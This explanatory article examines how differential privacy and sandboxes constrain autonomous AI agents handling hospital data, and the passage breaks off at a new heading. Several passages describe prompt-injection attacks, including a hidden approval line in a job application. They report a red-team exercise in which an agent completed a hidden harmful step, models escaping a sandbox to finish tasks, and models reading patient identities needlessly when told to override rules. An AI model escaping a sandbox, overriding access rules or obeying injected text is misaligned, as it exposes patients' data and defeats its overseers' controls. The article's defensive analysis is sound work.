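# Differential privacy and secure sandboxes as constraints on autonomous AI agents: what they guarantee and what is missing

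## What is an autonomous agent, and what does it mean to constrain one?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Agents search databases, send email, book appointments and write code, often with nobody watching each step. Hospitals and companies are now connecting agents to private data and need to know what would stop an agent from misusing it.

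Differential privacy (DP) and sandboxes, two techniques older than today's agents, can partly constrain them. DP sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probabilities of a computation's outputs. Programs usually meet this limit by adding random noise to their answers, so that the answers look much the same whether or not a given person's record is in the data. A sandbox is an environment that lets a program reach only the files, networks and system functions that someone has granted it. If the sandbox works, any attempt to reach beyond these fails. In an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* (2025), Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, called both techniques useful, but also called for much more technology of this kind before agents gain autonomy.

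### From answering to acting

The word "agent" has no settled meaning, and Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that even leading developers emphasize different things. OpenAI defines agents by their results, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines them by control, as systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Both definitions rest on a loop, which Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) use to describe an agent in *Agents That Know Too Much*, their survey of agent privacy. The model reasons about a goal, picks an action, observes what happened and repeats until the task is done.

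Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, define this loop formally for a test in which agents do doctors' work in an electronic record system. At turn *t* the agent chooses a tool call *a*ₜ based on its instruction and all its earlier observations, *o*₁ to *o*ₜ₋₁. The record system moves from state *s*ₜ to *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) and returns an observation *o*ₜ. A prescription changes the state, but a search does not. The tasks took 27 tool calls on average. The agent can affect the record system only through its tool calls, so limits can be placed on them. Each observation also feeds into later choices, so whoever writes the returned text has some influence over what the agent does next.

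Developers differ in how much of the loop they leave to the model. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-level scale of autonomy. The table gives an invented hospital example for each level.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only the wording of its answer | Everything the program does | Summarises a letter that a nurse pastes in |
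| Router | Which prepared path to follow | How each path works | Passes a message to billing or to reception |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | Which functions the program performs | Fills in the search terms for a monthly report |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how, and whether to go on | Which functions exist | Finds a patient, finds a free slot, books it, sends a confirmation |
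| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing about the program's course | Writes and runs its own statistical analysis |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk to people rises with each step up in autonomy, because people hand over more control each time. They based this on sorting the claims of product makers and researchers under ethical values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and did not measure harm. For privacy, at least, it is easy to see how the risk rises. A user could read the one database query that a simple interface issues, but a more autonomous agent, as Lahjouji and Colaco note, composes its own queries, retrieves more than it returns and combines results across steps, without a person inspecting each one.

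An agent can rank high on the scale and still have limits, because a developer can let a model make more decisions while restricting what those decisions can affect. Mitchell told the Institute for Security and Technology that an agent can write and run its own code inside a sandbox, and she reserved her strongest warning for agents that run without one. Her paper is less clear, since it defines full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which seems to rule out a sandbox.

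*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the user's role instead of the program's, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. An agent that writes its own code but waits for a person's approval before each run is at the top of Mitchell's scale but one level below the top of this one. Requiring approval may make little difference in practice. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw, and paid less attention the more requests they got. Autonomy is therefore best understood as how much of an agent's course of action no person specifies or approves, though some approvals are only nominal.

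### A hospital agent

Suppose a hospital gives an agent access to 10,000 patient records, with names, addresses, diagnoses, test results and doctors' notes. The agent has four tools: the database, a place to run code, a mail account and the appointments calendar. Managers and researchers ask it statistical questions, such as how many patients over 60 missed a diabetes check last year. Reception staff and patients ask it for appointments. With only the database, mail and calendar, it would be a multi-step agent. Because it also writes and runs its own code to analyse the records, it is at the top of Mitchell's scale.

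Agents with most of these abilities already exist. Kayser (2026) reports in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* that Amazon's phone agents for health systems now handle routine calls on their own, including booking appointments. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested could query records, order drugs, create appointments and send patients messages. Deployed agents usually have less freedom. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents with read-only access and templated actions, which propose a step for a clinician to confirm. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) report a trial at a university hospital in Brussels, where 28 physicians used an assistant mostly to summarise, look things up and draft notes. The hospital agent here therefore does somewhat more than is common in practice, and more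 than official advice recommends. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data.

The agent could do harm by mailing a patient list to the wrong person or cancelling the wrong appointment. It could also expose somebody by answering a question correctly. If a manager asks how many patients from a certain village have HIV and the answer is one, the neighbours may be able to work out who it is. And the agent could read records it doesn't need. An agent summarising one patient's heart history needs only that patient's relevant entries, but *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) reports that software connecting agents to record systems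 typically opens far more than a task requires.

When an agent reads data it doesn't need, this is hard to notice afterwards. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, gave five models clinical tasks that required no patient identities, along with a tool that returned identities anyway. They planted marker strings in 100 synthetic records to check whether anything the tool returned appeared in the final answer. Three of the five models called the tool needlessly at every level of written policy, from the loosest to the strictest. Under the strictest policy, between 48% and 93% of those needless calls left no marker in the answer, so a hospital that checked only what its agent wrote would have missed them.

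### Where the trouble comes from

Anthropic sorts the risks of its own agents by whether they come from the user, the model or an outside attacker. A user may direct the agent to do something harmful out of malice or carelessness, as when a clerk has it look up a neighbour's test results. The model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for. Better models make fewer plain mistakes, but they are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, and Anthropic has seen its models get out of a sandbox to finish a task. An outside attacker reaches the agent through its tools, files or network connection.

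An attacker's easiest way in is often plain text. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it for interview. The model may well do so. In the hospital, a patient could write "please answer in rhyme" in the box for the reason for the visit and receive an appointment letter in verse. That would be harmless, but another patient could enter a harmful instruction in the same box. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, warn that clinical notes imported from elsewhere could also carry such instructions.

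Prompt injection works because a language model receives commands and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. An older attack on websites, SQL injection, used a web form to slip commands into a database, and programmers learned to stop it by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no such separation, so David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection. He advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker can directly use every tool the agent has. In the hospital example, the attacker could use both the records and a mail account.

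The three origins also overlap. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher playing the attacker persuaded an employee to start an agent on a task with a hidden harmful step. The request appeared to the agent to come from a legitimate user, and it completed the harmful step in 24 of 25 runs.

### Shaping what a model tends to do, limiting what it can do

Developers can constrain an agent by working on the model, with training, written instructions and classifiers (smaller models that screen what goes in and out), or by restricting the environment it acts in. Restricting the environment limits what the agent can do, whereas work on the model, in Anthropic's account, changes only what it tends to do. For example, if the password to the payroll system never enters the agent's environment, the agent cannot leak it, whoever is to blame for the attempt.

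Measures that shape an agent's tendencies can be very effective. On a standard test, single injection attempts against one Claude model succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When the attackers could adapt and try a hundred times, they succeeded 5 to 6% of the time. Those odds may be acceptable for an office assistant, but a hospital with 10,000 records and a public mailbox has to assume that somebody will try a hundred times.

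Lee and colleagues tested both approaches on the same problem. In three models, needless calls to the identity tool fell from between 14% and 97% of trials under the loosest written policy to between 1% and 7% under the strictest. Under the strictest policy, silent access occurred only when the user told the model to override the rules or claimed that approval had already been given. Policies also led to missed calls that were necessary. Claude Opus 4.8, which never made a needless call, skipped 15% of the calls that other tasks required under one of the stricter policies. The researchers then added a check after a model proposed a call and before the call ran. In the one model tested this way, silent access fell from 3.7% of trials to almost nothing when the same model did the checking, and to zero when a different model or a fixed rule did it. These are best-case figures because every check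 used the same criterion of necessity that the researchers had used to label the tasks.

Only the fixed rule is a limit in the strict sense, because someone may persuade a model that checks another model's calls to allow one it should block. But people have to write the fixed rule correctly. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports that an audit of nine agents at a healthcare technology company produced four serious findings. All four were access keys stored where they should not have been, and none involved an attacker or a misbehaving model.

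### What counts as a guarantee

A guarantee, in the sense that matters for security, is a statement that holds against every adversary of a stated kind, as long as its stated assumptions hold. Anthropic's 0.1% is therefore not a guarantee, however low it is, because it describes the attacks that somebody tried. Take instead the claim that the hospital agent cannot send data outside the hospital's network. To be a guarantee it needs four parts:

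- a property, which says what will not happen: no traffic from the agent's environment reaches an address that is missing from an approved list;
- an adversary, which says who may try: anyone who can write text that the agent reads, and the model itself, but not a person who holds an administrator's password;
- assumptions, which say what has to be true: the operating system and the network filter work correctly, and the list contains only the hospital's own addresses;
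- a scope, which says where the claim stops: it covers network traffic, and leaves out what the agent shows on a screen and what staff forward afterwards.

Vendors often state only the property. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), which examines agents that help diagnose Covid-19 from X-rays, also lists what an attacker might target, including the patient records and the integrity of the diagnosis. It assumes the attacker has no access to the model's internals or the application's server, and it excludes attacks that compromise the model's supplier or only take the service offline. A hospital can see from these limits which dangers it still has to address by other means.

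Differential privacy and the sandbox both support statements of this form, but about different properties, and the hospital agent can satisfy one while violating the other. If the sandbox works perfectly and the manager asks how many people in the village have HIV, the answer "one" still reaches the manager through a channel the hospital opened. If every statistical answer carries the right amount of noise but the agent then mails the whole patient table to a stranger, the differential privacy guarantee still holds for those answers but doesn't cover the mailed table.

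## What exactly does differential privacy promise?

A hospital must know how much one patient's record could change the answer to a query before it can add the right amount of noise. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006) built differential privacy on this idea in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. They considered a trusted server that holds sensitive records, computes the true answer to a query, adds random noise and returns only the noisy answer. Earlier work had covered simple totals, and they proved that the method works for numerical queries in general, as long as the noise grows with the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's record can change the answer.

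### The definition

Let *M* be a computation that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be neighbouring datasets, meaning that they differ in one person's data. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Here exp(ε) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power ε. The probabilities come entirely from the noise. The bound holds whichever dataset is on the left. The original definition, now called pure differential privacy, had no δ. Researchers usually credit the δ to *Our Data, Ourselves*, a paper by Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues from the same year.

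The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. Suppose a neighbour suspects that a patient called Maria has epilepsy, and then sees a statistic from the hospital. By Bayes' rule, the neighbour's new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the statistic's probability if Maria has epilepsy to its probability if she doesn't. When δ is zero, differential privacy keeps this ratio between exp(−ε) and exp(ε), even if the neighbour already knows the other 9,999 records and has unlimited computing power.

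The older approach of removing names from the records sets no such limit. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recounts how Latanya Sweeney defeated it in 1997. She matched "de-identified" medical records with public voter lists on sex, postcode and date of birth, and found the records of the governor of Massachusetts. Those three facts single out about 87% of Americans. Differential privacy resists this kind of matching because its bound holds even if the observer knows everything else.

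### One count, worked through

A manager asks the hospital agent how many of the 10,000 patients have epilepsy, and the true answer is 120. Adding or removing one patient, or changing one patient's diagnosis, changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. The hospital chooses ε = 0.1 and draws its noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε, which is 1/0.1 = 10. The probability of drawing a value near *x* is proportional to exp(−|*x*|/10).

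Suppose the server returns 127. If Maria has epilepsy, the true count is 120 and the noise was 7. If she doesn't, the true count is 119 and the noise was 8. An answer of 127 is therefore more likely if she has epilepsy, by a factor of exp(−0.7)/exp(−0.8) = exp(0.1), or about 1.105. No answer could give a larger factor, because the two noise values never differ in size by more than 1. A neighbour who thought Maria had a 10% chance of having epilepsy can now raise that estimate to at most 10.9%, and one who started at 50% can raise it to at most 52.5%.

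This protection makes the answers the manager gets less accurate. Noise of scale 10 stays within 30 of zero in 95% of draws, and an error of 30 is large for a count of 120 but very small for a count of 3,000. For the village with one HIV patient, the reply could easily be −8 or 15, so the manager learns almost nothing from it, as should happen when a question is really about one person.

Many programs use Gaussian (bell curve) noise because it suits answers made of many numbers. If one patient can change each of 100 numbers by 1, Laplace noise must be scaled to the total change, 100, while Gaussian noise is scaled to the straight-line distance, √100, or 10. But the bell curve's tails fall so steeply that a very extreme answer can shift the odds by more than any fixed exp(ε). The δ in the definition allows for these rare answers.

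The (ε, δ) definition also permits worse disclosures. Near and Darais describe a program that picks one person at random from *n* people and publishes that person's data without noise. This program meets the definition once δ exceeds 1/*n*. For the hospital, a δ slightly above one in 10,000 would therefore allow somebody's complete record to be published. Analysts avoid this by setting δ far below 1/*n* or, as Near and Darais prefer, by using a newer variant of the definition (Rényi, zero-concentrated or Gaussian differential privacy) that allows Gaussian noise but rules out such a program.

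### What counts as one record

Neighbouring datasets differ in one person's data only if the hospital defines them that way. Its database may well hold one row per visit, and a programmer could easily treat each row as the unit of privacy. Near and Darais call this event-level privacy, as opposed to user-level privacy, where the unit is all of one person's data. They think the choice between the two matters more, in many ways, than the choice of ε.

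Suppose a dialysis patient visits a clinic 150 times a year. With event-level privacy at ε = 0.1, an observer can't learn much about whether she came on a particular Tuesday. The observer may still work out that she is on dialysis, because removing her from the data means removing 150 rows. Each removal can change the probability of an answer by a factor of up to exp(0.1), so removing all 150 can change it by a factor of up to exp(15), which is more than three million.

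The same arithmetic gives group privacy. If a computation is ε-differentially private for one person, it is *k*ε-differentially private for a group of *k* people, because their records can be swapped out one at a time. For a family of four in the epilepsy count, the factor is exp(0.4), about 1.5. If the guarantee includes a δ, the δ grows somewhat faster than *k*-fold. The protection weakens gradually as groups get larger, which is necessary because a statistic that no large group could influence would be useless.

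The hospital can restore user-level privacy by limiting how many rows each patient contributes. If it keeps at most 10 visits per patient, one patient can change a count of visits by at most 10, so the Laplace noise needs a scale of 100 for the same ε. The limit must cover the whole dataset, because a daily limit hides what a patient did on one day but not what they do every day.

Near and Darais suggest checking a unit of privacy by writing down two situations that an adversary would like to tell apart, such as "she has had fewer than 5 visits" and "she has had more than 100". If their datasets are not neighbours, the stated ε does not apply to that comparison.

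### Why the guarantee survives later use

Once the server has released a noisy answer, further work on that answer cannot weaken the guarantee unless somebody goes back to the records. This is called the post-processing property. It holds because any conclusion drawn from the answer corresponds to a set of answers that would have led to it, and the definition already limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any such set. The hospital agent can therefore round a noisy count, chart it or mail it to a journalist without further privacy loss. It can also replace a negative count with zero, although doing this routinely pushes averages up.

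Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, says any measure of privacy must have this property, because nobody can foresee what attackers will be able to do with a release in ten years. She also requires composition, which concerns repeated use of the same data.

In basic composition, the ε values of separate answers add up. If one answer can change the odds by a factor of up to exp(ε₁) and another by up to exp(ε₂), together they can change them by at most the product, exp(ε₁ + ε₂). Ten answers at ε = 0.1 therefore have a total ε of at most 1. The rule still holds if the person asking chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. Older techniques lack this property. For example, k-anonymity makes a table less detailed until every record looks like at least *k* − 1 others, but Cyffers points out that two such releases of the same data can together identify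 somebody uniquely.

Simple addition is too pessimistic when there are many answers. To reach the total, every answer would have to point the observer the same way, and random noise rarely obliges. Some answers make Maria's epilepsy look slightly more likely and others slightly less, so the shifts partly cancel, and their typical total grows with the square root of the number of answers. The advanced composition theorem turns this into a bound. For *k* answers at ε each, and any small δ′ that one is willing to accept, the total is at most

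ε × √(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) + *k*ε(exp(ε) − 1)

with δ′ as the probability term. A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 cost 10 by simple addition. With δ′ at one in a million, the theorem gives about 6.3. For ten answers it gives about 1.8, which is worse than the 1 that addition gives, so the theorem helps only when the answers are numerous.

### Training a model with differential privacy

Training a language model involves a very large number of steps over the same data, so it depends heavily on composition. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training repeatedly computes a gradient, which is the change to the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce its error on some examples, and moves the parameters a little in that direction. DP-SGD limits what any one example can contribute. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) gives the procedure, which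 has six steps once the bookkeeping is included:

1. **Sample.** The program picks a random batch of training examples.
2. **Compute.** It works out a separate gradient for each example, where ordinary training needs only their average.
3. **Clip.** It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length *b* down to *b*, without changing its direction. With *b* = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size. One example can now change the sum by at most *b*, so *b* is the sensitivity.
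4. **Add noise.** It adds Gaussian noise in proportion to *b*.
5. **Update.** It moves the parameters using the noisy average. This costs no further privacy, by the post-processing property.
6. **Account.** It adds the privacy loss of this step to the running total.

The random sampling also protects people. Most batches don't contain Maria's record, and an observer can't tell which ones do, so each step reveals less about her than it would if it used every record.

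Methods for bounding ε have improved a great deal. *Adversary Instantiation* credits Abadi and colleagues with the moments accountant, which could prove values of ε below 10 for an algorithm that earlier methods had bounded much more loosely. Others have tightened the analysis since. A newer paper may therefore report a lower ε because of better mathematics rather than added noise, in which case people's data were just as safe when the reported ε was higher.

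Private training usually makes a model worse. Cyffers reports that on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, the best ordinary model gets about 90% right, while one trained fully with differential privacy at ε = 8 gets 39.2%. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) adds that results depend heavily on settings such as the clipping length and the batch size, and that DP-SGD can amplify existing biases. In a hospital, the model would probably lose the most accuracy on patients with rare conditions. Their records can produce unusually long gradients, which clipping shortens, and there are too few of them to stand out from the noise.

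### VaultGemma

Google has trained a whole language model this way. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that its developers called the largest openly released model trained with differential privacy from the start. They trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, code and scientific articles as Google's earlier Gemma 2. They used DP-SGD throughout this training because adding privacy only during later fine-tuning does not protect what a model has already memorised.

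The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Ignoring δ, seeing the model's parameters can multiply an observer's odds that a given sequence was in the training data by at most about 7.4. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is slightly more than one divided by the number of sequences. That would be uncomfortably large for a program that might publish a random record, but it matters less here because Gaussian noise doesn't fail in that way.

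A more serious limit is that the guarantee applies to individual sequences. A long document can fill several sequences, and the developers sampled some documents up to seven times, counting each copy as a separate unit. By the general group rule, the bound for seven copies of a sequence is ε = 14, a factor of more than a million. The formal guarantee is even weaker for a person whose details appear on hundreds of web pages. The ε of 2 also can't be compared directly with an ε of 2 for whole patients.

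The developers also tested for memorisation. They took about a million samples of the training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Every earlier Gemma model reproduced a measurable share of the samples exactly or nearly exactly, but the developers detected no such reproduction by VaultGemma. This is encouraging for text that appears more than once, where the formal bound is weak, but the test covers only one method of extraction.

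The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, a 2019 model. The first three rows come from the *VaultGemma* paper. The last comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which measured the factual accuracy of each model's writing on scientific topics.

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
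|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Factual accuracy on science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

The developers put the gap at roughly five years of progress. Part of it comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe rather than from differential privacy, since VaultGemma used those of Gemma 2. But the sharp drop on trivia is to be expected with differential privacy, because DP-SGD limits how well the model can learn anything that appears in only a few sequences, whether it is an obscure fact or a private detail.

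### Facts about a population

Differential privacy lets an analyst learn about people in general, which can still expose a particular person. If the hospital publishes, with proper noise, that 80% of former workers at a local asbestos plant have lung disease, an insurer who knows that Tom worked there will now think he is probably ill and may raise his premium. This can happen even if Tom was never a patient at the hospital. The guarantee still holds, because the figure would have been about the same with or without his record.

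Near and Darais write that differential privacy "does not prevent somebody from making inferences about you". Under the traditional definition, a release caused inferential disclosure if it let someone guess a person's sensitive attribute more accurately. Later work showed that it is generally impossible to prevent this and still learn anything scientific from the data, because anyone who learns something about smokers in general also learns something about each smoker. The newer definition counts only what an observer could not have learned without that person's data, and differential privacy protects well against this kind of disclosure.

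No choice of ε can settle whether it was right to tell the insurer. Cyffers notes that people judge a flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject and type, and by the terms on which it is shared. Patients may be happy for a hospital to share a statistic with medical researchers but object if it shares the same statistic with insurers.

### How large an ε is too large?

The odds reading gives a first answer, and the table shows what pure differential privacy permits in the worst case. The last column gives the highest possible chance that an observer who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms will detect Maria's record if it is in the data.

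| ε | Odds multiplied by at most | A 10% suspicion can rise to | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 11% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 14% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% | 37% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% | 99% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

By this measure an ε of 5 or more guarantees very little, yet many real systems use such values. Near and Darais report a consensus that ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection in most cases, and note that many deployments fall between 1 and 20. At the upper end of that range, experiments show that the protection is not always meaningful. An older NIST blog post described values below 5 as conservative and values from 5 to 20 as robust in a variety of settings, partly because nobody had yet successfully attacked the deployed systems that used them. That record is useful evidence about past attackers, but it isn't a guarantee. NIST issued the final guidelines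 in March 2025, and Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, told NIST that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

Cyffers thinks critics make too much of the difficulty of choosing ε. She argues that privacy risk is hard to estimate by any method, and that people who reject differential privacy because they can't choose ε often end up with something less safe. For scale, she cites a 1965 survey technique in which each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes or no based on the second flip. People accepted this as protection for sensitive questions, and its ε is ln 3, about 1.1.

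In Cyffers's next example, people report their favourite emoji out of 3,790, and a similar scheme that returns the true one 75% of the time has an ε of about 9.3. The coin scheme also returns the truth 75% of the time, so she takes this as a sign that a large ε can be less alarming than it looks. But an observer's chance of guessing the truth rises from one in two to three in four under the coin scheme, and from one in 3,790 to three in four under the emoji scheme. The larger ε correctly reflects that the observer learns far more from the emoji scheme.

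The protection also depends on how the total ε was reached. If the hospital answers the epilepsy question once at ε = 10, the noise has a scale of 0.1, and anyone who rounds the reply gets the exact count more than 99% of the time. If it answers the same question 100 times at ε = 0.1, basic composition again gives a total of 10, but an observer who averages all 100 replies has a typical error of about 1.4, too much to tell 119 from 120 with any confidence. An agent that answers questions all day would build up its total in this second way, so the sum may overstate the real exposure, though only a tighter calculation can show by how much.

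For this reason, some researchers want to stop summarising the guarantee in a single pair of numbers. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) warn that one (ε, δ) pair gives an incomplete and possibly misleading picture, because it does not rule out attacks much more accurate than the mechanism allows. They propose reporting Gaussian differential privacy instead. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which examines the 2020 US census, shows that one can state separate guarantees for the different kinds of inference an attacker might attempt.

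Near and Darais show how easily a single (ε, δ) pair can mislead. The same guarantee, with a parameter of 0.1 in the zero-concentrated variant, converts to ε = 1.45 with a δ of 10⁻² and to ε = 4.39 with a δ of 10⁻²⁰. A vendor could advertise the first ε while a cautious engineer reports the second for the same software. Near and Darais advise publishing the original parameters, so that a hospital can redo the conversion with a δ that suits its 10,000 patients.

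## What can differential privacy protect when an agent handles private data?

Differential privacy is a property of a single computation, and an agent runs many of them, so a hospital using one has to choose which computations to make private. *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents* (Chaudhuri, 2025) describes how the problem has changed since around 2015, when researchers used differential privacy to stop sensitive training data from leaking out of classifiers. Ten years later, a user could tell an agent to go through their email and file the receipts from a trip. This gave the agent access to every other email too, and the worry was now whether it would use them properly.

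Differential privacy fits the 2015 problem best, but engineers can apply it at several points in a working agent. Where they apply it determines which data it protects and how it uses up the privacy budget (the total ε and δ the hospital will accept).

| Where the noise goes | What it protects | When it uses up the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | The text the model learns from | Once, during training |
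| Query interface | The records behind each statistic | With every new answer |
| Retrieval | The documents placed in the prompt | With every answer, or every use of a document |
| Synthetic data | The documents it imitates | Once, when the hospital creates it |
| In-context examples | The examples shown to the model | Once, if the agent reuses them |
| The agent's messages | The records it reads while writing | With every token |

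### Training and fine-tuning

A hospital is unlikely to train a language model from scratch, but it may fine-tune one by training an existing model further on its own letters and notes. DP-SGD works for fine-tuning too. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026), Sinha, a Google engineer, presents the software library behind VaultGemma as a tool for this purpose. The stated aim is to stop attackers from extracting the fine-tuning data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that completes programmers' code.

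Accuracy falls here as well. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were not in its earlier training data. They then used it to generate articles from the titles and checked each claim against the original. On AI topics, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% without any fine-tuning on these articles, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 produced no measurable gain in accuracy. On science topics, where the model had more prior knowledge, accuracy fell only from 56.1% to 53.5%.

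A further experiment showed that privately trained models learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the training text. This is partly what a hospital wants, since one patient's allergy should not end up in the model. But where the models lacked knowledge, they made false statements, which would be dangerous in a discharge letter.

Private training also doesn't protect what the agent reads later. An agent built on VaultGemma could still copy Maria's record into an email, because it would get the record from a tool call, not from its training.

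### A query interface

For statistics, the hospital can put a separate program between the agent and the records. The program returns noisy answers and subtracts the privacy loss of each from the budget. Whatever the agent then does with an answer is post-processing, so the guarantee holds even if the agent is careless or an attacker controls it by prompt injection. The attacker can use up the budget but can't learn more about Maria than the budget allows.

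This works only if the agent has no other way to read the same records. The hospital agent in the running example can read the whole database, so the hospital would have to remove that access or give the statistical work to another agent.

Protection also depends on which part of the system adds the noise. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) tests a different arrangement, in which a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, holds a patient's true values and calls a noise-adding tool before it answers an adversary's questions. The test covered 21,600 sessions, with ε between 0.01 and 0.1. Here the guarantee depends on the model calling the tool every time, and an injected instruction might cause it to skip the call.

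Analysts can make the privacy budget last longer by asking for no more accuracy than they need. Lahjouji and Colaco describe "utility-first" systems, where the analyst states the accuracy required and the program uses as little of the budget as it can to reach it. For example, cutting the error margin of the epilepsy count from 30 to 10 would raise the budget it uses from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.3. A manager who only wants to know whether a clinic has hundreds or thousands of patients could use far less.

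### Retrieval

An agent needs text to answer many questions, such as how doctors at the hospital usually manage a certain side effect. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds the documents most relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. Without protection, the model's answer may repeat these documents word for word.

*From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) explains the main private version, DPSparseVoteRAG. The program randomly splits the retrieved documents into groups and runs the model once on each group. Each run votes for the next token, and the program releases a noisy winner. One document can change only one vote. To save privacy budget, the program first checks, with noise, whether the groups agree with what the model would have written without any documents, and holds a private vote only when they don't.

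*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) builds on the observation that a few keywords are enough to answer most questions. Its system writes one draft per document, privately releases the words the drafts share most often, and has the model answer from those words alone. Zhang reports that this system starts to outperform a model without documents at about ε = 2 per answer, while the voting system mostly needs an ε of 10 or more to do so.

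Those figures are for one answer. If each costs ε = 10, basic composition gives a total of 1,000 after a hundred answers, which is no protection at all. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, reduced the total by giving each document its own budget:

1. The program ignores any document that has used up its budget.
2. It scores the remaining documents for relevance to the question.
3. Every document that scores above a fixed threshold pays for the answer, whether or not it ends up in the prompt.
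4. The most relevant of these go to a private answering method such as the voting system.

A document that falls below the threshold has no effect on the answer, so it incurs no privacy loss. Each document's total privacy loss therefore depends on how many questions use it, however many are asked. In tests with three language models, the method answered 100 questions at a total ε of 10 and usually did better than the same models without documents. An approach that counted a privacy loss for every document on every question needed a total ε of more than 1,000 to do as well.

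In those tests, each document could be used only once. Zhang, who also worked on *Private-RAG*, calculates that if each question has a 1% chance of using a document, the document has an even chance of still being available after about 70 questions. With a 25% chance, it has an even chance of lasting only two or three. Hospital questions tend to be about the same conditions, so the most useful records would become unavailable first. Wu and colleagues note that someone who repeats a question may get a good answer only the first time. They suggest keeping old answers and using them as documents, which causes no further privacy loss because the answers are already private.

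They also attacked their own system, using about 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors, one of the data sets closest to the hospital's. The attacker asked 30 tailored questions about a conversation to find out whether it was in the data set. The attack scored about 0.6 without protection and 0.5 with it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty. This shows that one attack failed on one data set. Zhang warns against reading it as proof that ε = 10 is safe, since that value permits a score of 0.99995. In these papers, Zhang found no justification for ε = 10 based on real deployments, and concludes that researchers use it because the methods start to become useful at that value.

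An agent that cites its sources by displaying them loses the differential privacy guarantee. The agent can display Maria's letter only if it is in the collection, so the definition limits the probability of displaying an identifiable letter like hers to at most δ, whatever the value of ε. A hospital that wants doctors to check answers against the original notes therefore has to protect those notes in some other way.

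### Synthetic data and in-context examples

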